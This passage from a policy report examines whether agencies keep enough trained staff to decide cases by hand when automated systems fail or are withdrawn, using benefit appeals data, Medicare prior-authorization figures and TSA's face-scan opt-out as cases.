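The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to contingency planning, SP 800-34, and a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Both apply to federal information systems whether or not they use AI, so they would cover a rule-based program like the one that refused Mrs Pell. OMB's memoranda on AI do not cover such programs.

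An agency begins contingency planning with a business impact analysis, in which it lists the work that depends on the system, estimates the harm if that work stops, and identifies what it would need to resume the work. The revised SP 800-34 includes a template for this analysis, according to a summary of the guide (NIST, 2010). The template's example of a severe cost is more than $1 million for temporary staff, overtime and fees. An agency can record extra staff as an expense of the outage without considering whether it could find people who can do the work.

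The analysis produces a maximum tolerable downtime, which is the longest the agency is willing to let the work stop. Swanson, who presented the revision for NIST in 2010, relates this limit to two others. The recovery time objective is how long the system itself may be down, and the recovery point objective is how much recent data the agency may lose.

Suppose the rent-supplement agency finds that claims can wait five days before tenants start to miss their rent. It might aim to restore the system within three days, leaving two days to clear the backlog. If it backs up its data every night, it loses at most a day's entries.

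These figures suit an outage. After a court order, however, the agency cannot lawfully restore the program in three days, and tenants still need their money within five. People must therefore be deciding claims before the maximum tolerable downtime runs out. To meet that deadline, the agency would have to work out how many people it needs, but it can complete the analysis without doing so.

In a bulletin on the guide's 2002 edition, NIST listed "the performance of IT functions using manual methods" as an interim measure, along with moving to another site or using other equipment. The 2010 edition still includes manual methods but says they are typically acceptable only for short disruptions. That limit is probably sensible for most IT work, but an agency most needs manual processing when an automated decision system is withdrawn for a long time, because it may have no lawful software to restore.

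Federal agencies also write continuity-of-operations plans, which cover essential functions instead of individual systems. Agencies typically plan to keep those functions going for up to 30 days, usually from another site. An agency that has to design, test and approve a new decision system could easily need longer than that.

The contingency controls in SP 800-53 come closer to addressing manual capacity. An agency's plan must assign roles to named people and explain how essential functions will continue during a disruption. The agency must train those people and test the plan at intervals it chooses. SP 800-34 suggests a discussion exercise for systems whose failure would do little harm, and a practical exercise, such as recovering the system from backups, for more important ones.

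An agency could pass such a test without anybody deciding a claim. The exercise might show that engineers can restore the program at a second site in six hours, which is useful, but not if a court has banned the program. An audit has the same problem if it checks only whether the agency has a plan and has tested it. The auditor would have to ask what the people named in the plan did during the exercise.

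The standards are even less suited to a system that makes wrong decisions. A system that applies the wrong rule to every claim is still running, so its errors would not trigger a contingency plan that starts only when the system goes down.

### Fail-safes and fallbacks

A fail-safe stops a system or switches it to a harmless state when something goes wrong, while a fallback lets the agency keep deciding cases. An agency may need both, because a program that wrongly refuses claims has to stop before anyone can correct those decisions.

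Whether a fail-safe is enough depends on what the system decides. If Robodebt had stopped whenever it lacked Mr Doyle's fortnightly pay, he would have received no bill, and the government could have investigated later. Stopping a debt system mostly delays the agency, but Mrs Pell gets no money while the program is stopped. An agency can protect existing recipients of the supplement by repeating last month's payment, but a new claimant has no payment to repeat.

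The agency could also pay all new claimants provisionally and check their claims later. This would keep tenants in their homes for a few weeks. But some would have to repay money they had already spent, and caseworkers would still have to decide the claims.

The EU's AI Act does not require a fallback of this kind. Article 15 requires developers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible against errors and faults. They may use technical redundancy, which can include "backup or fail-safe plans". A second server would count, and so might a rule that the model produces no result when its data is corrupt. These plans are optional, and the duty falls on the developer, who has no caseworkers to take over. Like OMB's fail-safe requirement for US agencies, the article is meant to prevent harm from the system's operation. Because the EU postponed its high-risk rules, the article will not apply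 to benefit systems until December 2027.

Article 26 of the act could make a fallback necessary. If an agency has reason to think that using a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the regulator. The article does not specify how the agency should decide cases in the meantime. Suspension would leave an agency with no caseworkers unable to pay anyone, so it would have a strong incentive to conclude that the risk was not serious enough to require suspension.

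### What a plan would have to specify

To prove that an agency can decide cases by hand, a plan needs figures that outsiders can check. The most important are how many people are trained and legally authorised to decide cases, how many cases they can decide in a day, and when they last did so without the system. For the rent supplement, the entry might read: "On 14 October, 60 caseworkers decided 900 claims with the program switched off, using payslips and an exported copy of the payroll records." At that rate, an agency that receives 10,000 claims a week could decide slightly less than half of them by hand.

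The number of people should exclude anyone who would be busy with appeals or repairs during a failure. The daily figure should come from an ordinary mix of claims, including awkward ones like Mrs Pell's, because caseworkers could decide 900 simple claims much faster. The date matters because staff leave and rules change, so an exercise from three years ago is weak evidence that the agency could cope today.

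A one-day exercise would be a fair test of an agency's plan for an outage. To prepare for the system's withdrawal, staff would have to work without it for several weeks, long enough for holidays, illness and other work to reduce their numbers. To test its plan for a system that makes wrong decisions, the agency could plant an error in a test copy and measure how long staff take to notice it and get permission to stop the system. Caseworkers could then reopen a sample of the test copy's refusals to check whether the stored records are good enough to correct them.

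Such exercises take caseworkers away from other duties, and claimants should not have to accept worse decisions because of them. The agency could limit both problems by having caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the program's answers, then comparing the two results before it sends any letters. Where the results differ, the caseworker or the program has made a mistake, and the agency would want to know about either kind.

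## How much staff opt-outs and appeals keep in place

An agency with no tested contingency plan still employs some people who can decide cases by hand, because some claimants opt out and others appeal. The number of these staff depends on how many claimants opt out or appeal, which varies widely between programmes.

### Before or after the decision

If Mrs Pell opts out, she goes without the rent supplement while she waits for a caseworker's decision, which might take three weeks. The program might have paid her within a day. If she appeals the program's refusal, she goes without the money until somebody reverses it. Either way, the delay usually harms her more than it harms the agency, although an agency that claims a debt may have to wait for its money during an appeal.

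To opt out, a person has to foresee a problem, as with the free-text field in German tax returns. By the time she can appeal, she knows that something may have gone wrong. Appeals therefore probably bring officials a higher share of mistaken decisions than opt-outs do. An agency that wants to correct errors with few staff could reasonably prefer appeals.

Opt-outs do more than appeals to maintain staff's ability to decide claims by hand. A caseworker who takes an opted-out claim starts with the payslips and the tenancy agreement, works out the income and decides. Many of these claims will be routine, and routine claims are most of what staff would face if the program stopped. An official who hears an appeal usually starts from the refusal and the reasons for it. That official gets good at finding mistakes and applying awkward provisions like the one on early wages, but has less practice at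 collecting evidence or deciding ordinary claims quickly.

An agency can make its appeals more like fresh decisions. People who disagree with a decision on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can go to a tribunal. In 2019 officials began contacting claimants at this stage, where appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23 per cent that January to 39 per cent in December, according to DWP's statistical bulletin *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). DWP links the rise to the new approach, though other things may have changed that year. By early 2026 the share had fallen to 26 per cent.

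### What 17 caseworkers can do

The figures in this example are invented. An agency decides 100,000 cases a month with software. Deciding a case by hand takes an hour, and a caseworker has 120 productive hours a month, so the agency would need about 833 caseworkers to decide every case that way.

If 2 per cent of claimants opt out, caseworkers decide 2,000 cases a month, which takes about 17 people. If the program refuses 20 per cent of claims, claimants appeal against 5 per cent of those refusals, and each appeal takes two hours, the agency also needs about 17 people to handle the resulting 1,000 appeals a month.

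If the program stops for a month, 17 people can decide 2,040 cases, which leaves about 98,000 undecided. After three months the backlog is about 294,000. The agency would need 816 more caseworkers to stop the backlog growing, and another 68 for a year to clear the first month's backlog.

The table changes one assumption at a time. For appeals, the assumption is that staff set their appeal cases aside during the outage and decide new claims at the normal speed, which is generous.

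| Assumption | Caseworkers kept | Cases undecided after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of claimants opt out | 17 | 98,000 |
| 10% of claimants opt out | 83 | 90,000 |
| Claimants appeal against 5% of refusals | 17 | 98,000 |
| Claimants appeal against 20% of refusals | 67 | 92,000 |
| Claimants appeal against every refusal | 333 | 60,000 |
| Claimants appeal against 5% of refusals, and an appeal takes half an hour | 4 | 99,500 |

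The share of cases that opt-out staff can decide is the opt-out rate. For appeals staff, it is the refusal rate multiplied by the appeal rate and by the length of an appeal relative to an ordinary decision, or 0.2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.02. The size of the caseload doesn't affect either share, because an agency with ten times as many claims would also keep ten times as many caseworkers.

Even if every refused claimant appealed, the agency would keep only 40 per cent of the staff it needs, because nobody appeals against an approval. If the software makes fewer mistakes, fewer people have grounds to appeal, so the agency keeps fewer caseworkers just as it comes to depend more on the software. An agency also loses staff if it shortens appeals by having officials rerun the program, as the last row shows.

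An agency can also reduce its opt-out rate by understaffing the human route. If it cuts the number of opt-out caseworkers from 17 to 12, they can decide only 1,440 of the 2,000 cases that arrive each month. After six months, 3,360 people are waiting, which is more than two months' work. Many applicants who hear about the wait will choose the program, and the agency can then cite low demand as a reason to cut more posts.

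### Health insurance refusals in the United States

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. In 2024, 33 million people in Medicare belonged to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. These insurers require prior authorization, or approval in advance, for many services.

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. The insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, or roughly 380,000, at least in part. About 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

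At these rates, the invented agency would receive about 890 appeals a month. If each took two hours, they would keep 15 caseworkers busy, slightly fewer than in the original example.

Insurers have published reversal rates for 2025, but they didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate take-up from these rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. This is lower than the 2024 figure, but it doesn't show that the rate fell, because it covers fewer insurers and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

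The reversal rate was only 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to file a second appeal. The other two markets have no automatic outside review. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the rates differ because automatic review gives Medicare Advantage insurers more reason to look carefully at the first appeal.

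Reversal rates also vary widely by service. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that patients and providers appealed against 18 per cent of those refusals, and that the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals appealed. For inpatient rehabilitation, insurers reversed 43 per cent, according to the American Hospital Association.

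These figures measure how often people challenge an insurer's refusals, but none of them separates automated refusals from those made by staff. KFF thinks typical response times of about a day partly reflect the growing use of AI and electronic systems, but a clerk could also answer that quickly.

### Disability benefits in the UK

British claimants challenge decisions on PIP more often. From 2021 to 2025, DWP made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment and awarded the benefit in 54 per cent of them. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20 per cent of the 3.6 million decisions, including some awards they thought too low, and appealed 7 per cent. Tribunals overturned 3 per cent of the 3.6 million at a hearing.

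At that rate, the invented agency would reconsider 20,000 cases a month. If each took two hours, it would keep 333 caseworkers, or 40 per cent of full manual capacity, and if each took half an hour it would keep 83. An agency can therefore keep far more staff than the 2 per cent example suggests when a benefit depends on disputed judgments about someone's health. The tribunal stage adds less to the agency's staffing because tribunal members don't work for the agency.

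For PIP, however, a health professional assesses the claimant and a DWP case manager, not software, makes the decision. People might challenge automated decisions more often because they distrust software, or less often because they assume a computer has applied the rules correctly.

DWP's recent experience also shows how quickly an agency can add reviewing staff. A reconsideration took a median of 87 days in October 2025. From that month, officials cleared more requests than they received. *Personal Independence Payment*, DWP's answer to a parliamentary question, says this coincided with an increase in decision-making staff. The median fell to 79 days in January 2026 and 43 in April.

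Other work may have suffered. Over the year to April, the median time to decide a new claim rose from 14 weeks to 18, and officials cleared 18 per cent fewer planned reviews of existing awards. New claims had also increased, so DWP did not necessarily move staff between tasks. But DWP could draw on staff who still decide these claims every day, while the 17 caseworkers in the example would have no such colleagues.

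The tribunal has kept up less well. In 2025/26 it received 10 per cent more social security appeals than the year before but closed 14 per cent fewer, according to the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for January to March. The *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for April to June reports that the tribunal received 46,000 appeals in that quarter and closed 31,000. It then had 129,000 open cases, which would take more than a year to close at that rate, though the count may be about 5,000 too high.

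A social security appeal took 37 weeks on average. A claimant who first waited six weeks for a reconsideration would wait about ten months in total for an answer. An appeals system this far behind when its computers are working is unlikely to have spare staff during an outage.

### Few separate figures for automated decisions

Nobody seems to have published counts of requests for human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. In July 2025 an MP asked how many automated or AI-assisted benefit decisions had been overturned on appeal since 2020. The minister gave no number, replying in DWP's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) that some processes are automated but that decisions on entitlement and value have "a human decision maker involved".

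But in another answer, DWP told parliament that some of its decisions fell under Article 22(1), which is hard to reconcile with the position JUSTICE described. DWP has also said that all its benefit processes include review or appeal, even where data protection law doesn't require it. This is good for claimants, but it may explain the missing figures, because someone who contests an automated decision would probably ask for an ordinary reconsideration, and DWP would count it with all the others.

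Guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, also blurs the two. Its *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* includes a model letter that calls the request "your appeal" and promises that a review panel will consider it.

PIP gives some idea of what separate figures might show. DWP automatically disallows a claim if the applicant doesn't return a form by the deadline. After it changed the time allowed for the form, more people asked for reconsideration of these refusals, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose sharply in July 2021. "Automatic" may only mean that officials had no choice, so this is weak evidence about decisions made by software. But it suggests that simple refusals, which are the easiest to automate, can be among the easiest to overturn.

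In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, taxpayers filed 78 per cent of income tax returns electronically in 2024, but the automated share of cases was only 15.93 per cent, up from 12.88 per cent in 2023, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024*. Officials apparently still worked on about five cases out of six. If they could decide those cases without the computer, taking over the automated ones would add only about 19 per cent to their caseload. But many officials may check just one entry on a return, so the increase in their work would probably be larger.

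The state's figure doesn't show how many cases went to an official because the taxpayer used the free-text field. A count of entries wouldn't measure how many people prefer a human, either. PwC Deutschland's *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?* (2025) warns that the field looks optional but that taxpayers sometimes have to use it to disclose facts the rest of the form doesn't cover.

German tax offices received 3.05 million objections in 2021 and granted 63.4 per cent of those they settled, according to Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (2022). ADS's *Forum Ausgabe 36*, a tax advisers' magazine, puts the success rate for 2024 at 68 per cent. Neither figure is broken down by whether the assessment was automated.

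### Why people do not appeal

Research on administrative burden, the effort and distress of dealing with the state, gives agencies several reasons to doubt that a 5 per cent appeal rate means the other 95 per cent of refused claimants are satisfied. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who made the term widely known, divide the burden into learning about a procedure, complying with it and coping with the stress.

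People have to learn that they can appeal and what they would be appealing against. *You reap what you code* (2023), a Child Poverty Action Group report on Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, found that choices in the digital design prevent claimants from understanding decisions about their claims. If Mrs Pell's online account shows only "income: $2,200", she may assume that she has misunderstood the rules.

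She then has to make the request. *Computer says no* (2023), a report on challenges to Universal Credit decisions, lists submitting the request as one of the problems claimants face. When DWP asked PIP claimants how to improve reconsideration, they wanted to apply online and to get the form with the decision letter, according to DWP's summary of the research. Some also wanted to keep the telephone option. Small obstacles like a missing form matter more when there is a deadline, because claimants can miss it while looking for documents such as an old payslip.

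Differences between insurers also suggest that appeal rates reflect more than satisfaction. In 2024, members of CVS Health's Medicare Advantage plans appealed against 19.9 per cent of refusals, and Kaiser's members against 1.6 per cent. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, and the two insurers may refuse different services. Even so, CVS members were probably not twelve times as likely to have a reason to object.

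Fear of losing an award may stop people from challenging it. A PIP claimant with a low award could gain from a reconsideration but could also lose the award. DWP's figures show that, of the people who reported a change in their condition over the last five years, 44 per cent got more money, 3 per cent had their award cut and 6 per cent lost it. These were reviews after a change of circumstances, not reconsiderations, but a claimant who depends on the money may not distinguish between the two.

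An opt-out is easier to use than an appeal because an applicant can tick a box without having to find a mistake. But applicants still have to be told about it, and they may worry that asking for a caseworker will make them look suspicious. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that people are happy with the software.

### What reversal rates can show

The 80.7 per cent reversal rate in Medicare Advantage covers only refusals that were appealed, so it can't be taken as the share of all refusals that were wrong either. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and so are people whose doctors will help. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. In that case, the original refusal may have been correct on the evidence available.

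HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the refusals, and doctors read the medical records for some of them. The office estimated that 13 per cent of such refusals were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier OIG study found that insurers reversed about 75 per cent of the refusals that people appealed in 2014–16. That study covered other years and also included refusals to pay for treatment already given, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

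Applying the two rates to the invented agency gives a rough idea of what appeals miss. The program refuses 20,000 claims a month, of which 13 per cent, or 2,600, are wrong. Claimants appeal against 1,000 refusals and win 750. If each successful appeal corrects a real mistake, 1,850 wrong refusals remain unchallenged, more than twice as many as appeals put right. Applying the 75 per cent success rate to all refusals would give 15,000 wrong ones, nearly six times the true number.

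The British figures are similarly mixed. Tribunals found for the claimant in 65 per cent of the initial PIP decisions they heard from 2021 to 2025, but these were only 3 per cent of all initial decisions. DWP and its critics can each cite the figure that suits them, but neither is the error rate. Estimating that rate requires examining decisions that nobody challenged.

### The case for a small staff

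A government could reasonably decide that 17 caseworkers are enough. Paying 833 in case the program fails would use up much of the money automation saves, and most of them would have little to do. If the program gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong and everyone affected appeals, 17 caseworkers can correct all 1,000 mistakes each month. They can also handle the urgent cases in a short outage. The agency receives 5,000 claims a day, assuming 20 working days a month, and the 17 caseworkers can decide about 100 of them. The rest can wait until the program is running again.

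This argument works if errors are rare, unrelated and easy to reverse. Software errors are often related, as they were in Robodebt. If a bad update makes 10 per cent of decisions wrong and everyone affected appeals, the 17 caseworkers need almost ten months to correct one month's mistakes.

Whether a mistake is reversible depends on how long the person can wait. A tax refund that arrives six weeks late is a nuisance for most people. Patients who appealed against the refusal of a nursing facility place waited about six days for an answer, according to the Medicare Rights Center, though 17 per cent waited ten days or more. Even six days is a long time for somebody who is ready to leave hospital and has nowhere suitable to go.

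An agency also can't tell from its appeals whether errors are rare, since most people who are wrongly refused may never appeal. It could find out cheaply by checking a random sample, as the inspector general did, but the checkers must be able to reach the right decision from the records. Even a government that wants as few staff as possible therefore needs some who can do more than rerun the program.

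An agency could also choose a number of caseworkers between 17 and 833. It could work out how many of its claimants would suffer serious harm if they waited a month, and keep enough staff to decide those cases. If that were one claimant in ten, it would need 83 caseworkers. Opt-outs and appeals instead tie the number of staff to how many people ask for a human.

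## The opt-out from face scans at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the security checkpoints at US airports and uses cameras to check that travellers match the photos on their IDs. Travellers can decline the scan and have an officer compare their face with the photo instead. A benefit claimant who opts out of an automated decision might wait weeks for a caseworker, but a traveller should lose only a few seconds because the officer is already at the desk. The number of officers available to check IDs by eye therefore depends very little on how many travellers opt out.

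### At the checkpoint desk

A traveller puts a driving licence or passport into a reader at the desk. The reader checks whether the document looks genuine, and it finds the traveller's flight booking. Newer readers, known as CAT-2, also have a camera that photographs the traveller. Software converts the new photo and the one on the ID into two sets of numbers, measures how similar they are, and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. This is called one-to-one matching because the software compares one face with one photo. The officer sees the result and decides whether to let the traveller through.

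The threshold affects how much work is left for the officer. A higher threshold makes it harder to travel on somebody else's ID, but it also wrongly rejects more people using their own, such as a man who has grown a beard since his licence photo.

If a traveller declines the face scan, the officer compares the traveller's face with the ID photo by eye. If a scan fails to find a match, the officer may take another picture, ask for a second ID, or do the same visual check. The opt-out and the fallback are therefore the same task, done by the same officer.

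Declining the scan affects only the face comparison. The ID reader still examines the document and looks up the booking, so officers get no practice doing those steps without it. If the readers broke down, officers would have to inspect each ID by eye and check the name against a boarding pass, as they did before TSA had the machines.

TSA also has separate Touchless ID lanes for members of PreCheck, a scheme that gives faster screening to travellers who have passed a background check. Members who opt in to Touchless ID can usually walk up to the camera without showing a document. The software uses one-to-many matching, which means it searches for the traveller's face in a gallery of photos that the government already holds. Travellers who do not opt in go to an ordinary desk.

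TSA began exploring face recognition in 2017 and was using it at 16 airports when a group of senators wrote to object in 2023. By May 2025 it had more than 2,100 devices at over 250 airports and planned to reach more than 430, according to *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI. Officers at the roughly 180 airports still waiting for devices were comparing every face by eye.

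### How often officers have to step in

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, reported in January 2025 that the checkpoint technology was more than 99 per cent accurate in tests, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The trade news site MeriTalk reports that matching on CAT-2 succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time for volunteers who described themselves as white and 98 per cent for those who described themselves as Black. Matches therefore failed at least twice as often for Black volunteers.

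The camera also has to find a face before the software can try to match it. In tests of a prototype for PreCheck, this step succeeded 88 to 97 per cent of the time, and less often for volunteers with darker skin. At 88 per cent, about one traveller in eight would need help. DHS's remedy was to let somebody take the picture manually.

Even if face matching succeeds 99 per cent of the time, officers still regularly have to compare faces by eye. Suppose a checkpoint handles 10,000 travellers a day. If the match fails for 1 per cent and another 1 per cent decline the scan, officers compare 200 faces. At ten seconds each, this takes 33 minutes. If every camera failed, comparing all 10,000 would take about 28 hours of officers' time, or three to four extra shifts.

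These invented figures illustrate why a full fallback requires far less staffing here than at the benefits agency, where each claim took an hour and the fallback needed 833 caseworkers. As long as TSA keeps an officer at each desk, it can have enough officers for a full fallback without planning for one.

### What the oversight board's staff found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that checks whether counter-terrorism measures respect people's rights, began looking into face recognition at airports in 2019. Its staff wrote a report, but the board never voted on it. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* explains that President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one active member and no quorum. That member made the report public in May 2025,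 but it was unclear whether the leaders of TSA or DHS accepted the findings.

The staff wanted face recognition to remain optional, according to the news site The Record. They also found that TSA was inconsistent in putting up signs and following its own instructions, so some travellers might reach the camera without seeing a notice that they can decline.

Travellers who object afterwards can complain to TSA, but its complaint system has no category for face recognition, as Buolamwini and colleagues point out. The board's staff still identified 97 complaints that mentioned it between May 2023 and February 2024, or about ten a month. The number probably understates dissatisfaction, because the staff could find only complaints that mentioned the technology.

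A separate category would make complaints easier to count, but a reply after the flight cannot replace a visual check at the airport.

The staff also called on TSA to publish data on its use of the technology. An opt-out rate for each airport would be especially useful, because a single national rate would not show differences between airports. If 3 per cent of travellers declined the scan at one airport and almost nobody did at a similar one nearby, the second might have signs that are hard to see or unhelpful officers.

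### The Algorithmic Justice League survey

The survey by Buolamwini and colleagues addresses whether travellers are told they can opt out. It covers trips from March 2024, when TSA's programme became fully operational, to 2 June 2025. Travellers submitted 420 "scorecards" about 91 airports, answering set questions and describing their experience in their own words. The researchers tagged the written answers by hand so they could count them.

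According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99 per cent of respondents said that no officer had told them they could opt out of face scans. Nearly three in four said they had received no notice of the scans, and half did not report seeing a sign. Of those who opted out, 67 per cent reported bad treatment.

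These percentages describe only the people who answered the survey. The League, which recommends that TSA stop using face recognition altogether, put the survey on its website and circulated it through social media, email and newsletters. This was part of a campaign that also told travellers about their right to decline. Someone who argued with an officer is more likely to look for such a survey than someone who walked through without trouble, so 67 per cent is probably too high for travellers in general.

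The bias could go in the opposite direction for awareness of the opt-out. People who read the League's newsletters are more likely than most to know that they can decline, so awareness may be lower among the general public than among the respondents.

The finding on verbal notice seems more reliable than the one on bad treatment. If officers routinely told travellers they could opt out, a survey with hundreds of answers from 91 airports should have found more than a handful who had been told, even with a skewed sample. The figure on signs is harder to interpret, because distracted travellers can easily miss a sign that is there.

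The survey is also good evidence that some officers have treated people badly for declining the scan, since honest reports can show this even without a random sample. But the 420 scorecards from 91 airports average fewer than five per airport, too few to show which airports have a problem. TSA could find out by sending its own staff through randomly chosen checkpoints as ordinary travellers to decline the scan and record what the officers said and how long the check took.

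TSA says that the scan is voluntary, that signs at the checkpoint explain this, and that travellers who decline keep their place in the queue. If officers follow that policy, this opt-out is much easier to use than most, because the traveller doesn't have to fill in a form or give a reason. But the traveller has only a few seconds to decide and has to speak up in front of a uniformed officer, with a queue behind and a plane to catch. In that position, many people would do what the officer seems to expect.

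### The legal basis for declining

The opt-out has a weak legal basis. It comes from DHS Directive 026-11, an internal policy on face recognition that DHS removed from its website in February 2025. *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, reports that staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not tell whether the directive still applied and asked DHS to clarify. The staff also found that DHS's chief privacy officer had not carried out the review of TSA's face recognition that the directive required. OMB's general opt-out for AI had provided a second basis, but OMB withdrew it in April 2025.

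TSA can therefore offer the choice in practice without a clear duty to keep offering it. Senators from both parties introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act in the same week as the board's report. In a summary quoted by The Record, one sponsor, Jeff Merkley, claims that TSA plans to "eventually make it mandatory". This is an opponent's account, and TSA describes the scan as voluntary. Still, a statutory right would be harder to withdraw than one in a directive that the department can take down.

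If TSA made the scan mandatory, travellers would lose the opt-out, but officers would keep the ability to check faces by hand as a fallback, because they would still have to deal with failed matches. A benefits agency that removed its opt-out could also lose its caseworkers.

An audit published in September 2026 gives travellers a reason to want an opt-out. The DHS inspector general had begun it by February 2025, according to *US Inspector General to audit TSA’s use of facial recognition technology* (Bielby, 2025). *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reports that the detailed findings are classified, but that the public summary describes a "significant weakness" in the technology's ability to protect the privacy of passenger data. Cope and Ladun write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that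 has long opposed the scans.

Without the details, outsiders can't judge how serious the weakness is or whether anyone has exploited it. In 2019 an attacker obtained images of 184,000 travellers from one of DHS's face recognition pilots. A traveller who declines the face scan doesn't add a new photo to the system, though the reader still processes their ID.

### Accuracy and choice

The usual argument for a human alternative, that a person may notice what the software missed, is weaker for face matching. The oversight board's staff found that good systems can match faces better than trained people. An officer who compares thousands of strangers with small, old photos will make mistakes, and may make more near the end of a shift.

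There is a reasonable case against the opt-out. Someone travelling on the passport of a cousin who looks like them would probably have a better chance of fooling an officer than a camera, so they would have reason to decline the scan. A security agency could argue that it should not let people choose the easier check.

The strength of this argument depends on how often the cameras catch impostors. The published success rates are weak evidence of that, because they appear to measure how often the software recognised volunteers as themselves. A machine that reported a match for everybody would score 100 per cent on that test without catching any impostors. DHS may well have good figures on impostors too, but they would be separate from these.

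In November 2024, a bipartisan group of twelve senators raised a broader objection in a letter to the inspector general, writing that TSA had given Congress no evidence that it needed face recognition to catch fraudulent documents, shorten waits or keep terrorists off planes. The document reader already checks the ID without the camera, and officers screen every traveller's body and bags regardless of the ID check. An impostor who fools the officer has therefore passed only one of several checks, although a false identity could still help them evade the government's watch lists.

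The board's finding also applies only to good systems under good conditions. Poor lighting, a worn licence or a camera that cannot find a face can leave the traveller with no result, and an officer is then better than the machine because the officer can still reach an answer.

The main reasons to keep the manual check are that some travellers don't want a scan and that some scans fail. Both hold even if officers are no more accurate than the software. A government that accepts the first reason lets people choose a slightly less reliable check for the sake of privacy, which seems defensible while the added risk is small. It would be harder to defend if TSA published evidence that impostors were using the opt-out.

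### Electronic gates

TSA has started to test electronic gates in place of the usual checkpoint desk. In June 2026, *TSA trials 'e-gates' security setup at major East Coast hub* (Cudahy, 2026) reported that the agency had quietly installed its first such gates at Charlotte, in North Carolina. A week later, *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (ABC News, 2026) reported that three major airports had the gates, which were open to travellers with PreCheck or Touchless ID. The trial reached Newark, near New York, around the start of September, according to *TSA brings new 'e-gates' to Newark* (Cudahy, 2026).

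Touchless ID has also spread, and by late November enough airlines and airports offered it for a travel site to publish a guide to them, Cudahy's *Every airport with TSA PreCheck Touchless ID* (2026). Liang's *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (2026) links the gates to a wider move towards digital identity, which includes driving licences on phones and face checks by the border agency.

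TSA could keep an officer at every self-service gate, in which case little would change. The savings would come from having one officer watch several gates, which would also change the checkpoint's capacity for manual checks.

Six gates that each let a traveller through every ten seconds would handle 2,160 people an hour. If 2 per cent of them need help, an officer sees 43 people an hour. Each check takes perhaps 30 seconds, because the officer has to handle the ID as well as look at the face. That adds up to about 22 minutes of work, so one officer is enough on an ordinary day. If the gates stop working, the same officer can check only 120 people an hour, less than 6 per cent of those arriving.

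These numbers are also invented, but with such gates the demand for help would determine the number of officers, just as it determined the number of caseworkers, 17, at the benefits agency.

For now, TSA has a reserve of trained staff that the benefits agency lacks. The gates serve only travellers in particular schemes, and everyone else still goes to a desk with an officer. If the gates failed, TSA could send their users to those desks, where queues would grow but officers would already know how to do the check. It could probably also move in officers from other parts of the checkpoint, since comparing a face with a photo takes far less training than assessing a claim for disability benefit. A shortage of officers who can check faces would become serious only if TSA extended the gates to most travellers and removed most of the desks.

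The opt-out could worsen sooner. A PreCheck member who dislikes the gates can use a staffed desk, but each desk that TSA replaces lengthens the queues at the rest. The scan would still be voluntary, but a traveller who declined it might wait 25 minutes instead of five. TSA could show whether this was happening by publishing the average waits at the gates and staffed desks in each airport, and the number of travellers who declined.

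## Trelleborg's automated social assistance and its caseworkers

Trelleborg, a municipality of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, began using robotic process automation (RPA) to decide some claims for social assistance in early 2017. The software decided about a third of the claims at most, and many of the caseworkers moved to helping claimants find work. The evidence suggests that the municipality lost less of its manual capacity than it would have if software had replaced most of the caseworkers, as writers on automation often say it did.

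### From application to payment

Social assistance in Sweden supports people whose needs other benefits do not cover. Municipalities pay it, and claimants must do what they can to support themselves. One part of the payment follows a national norm, and the other covers reasonable personal expenses.

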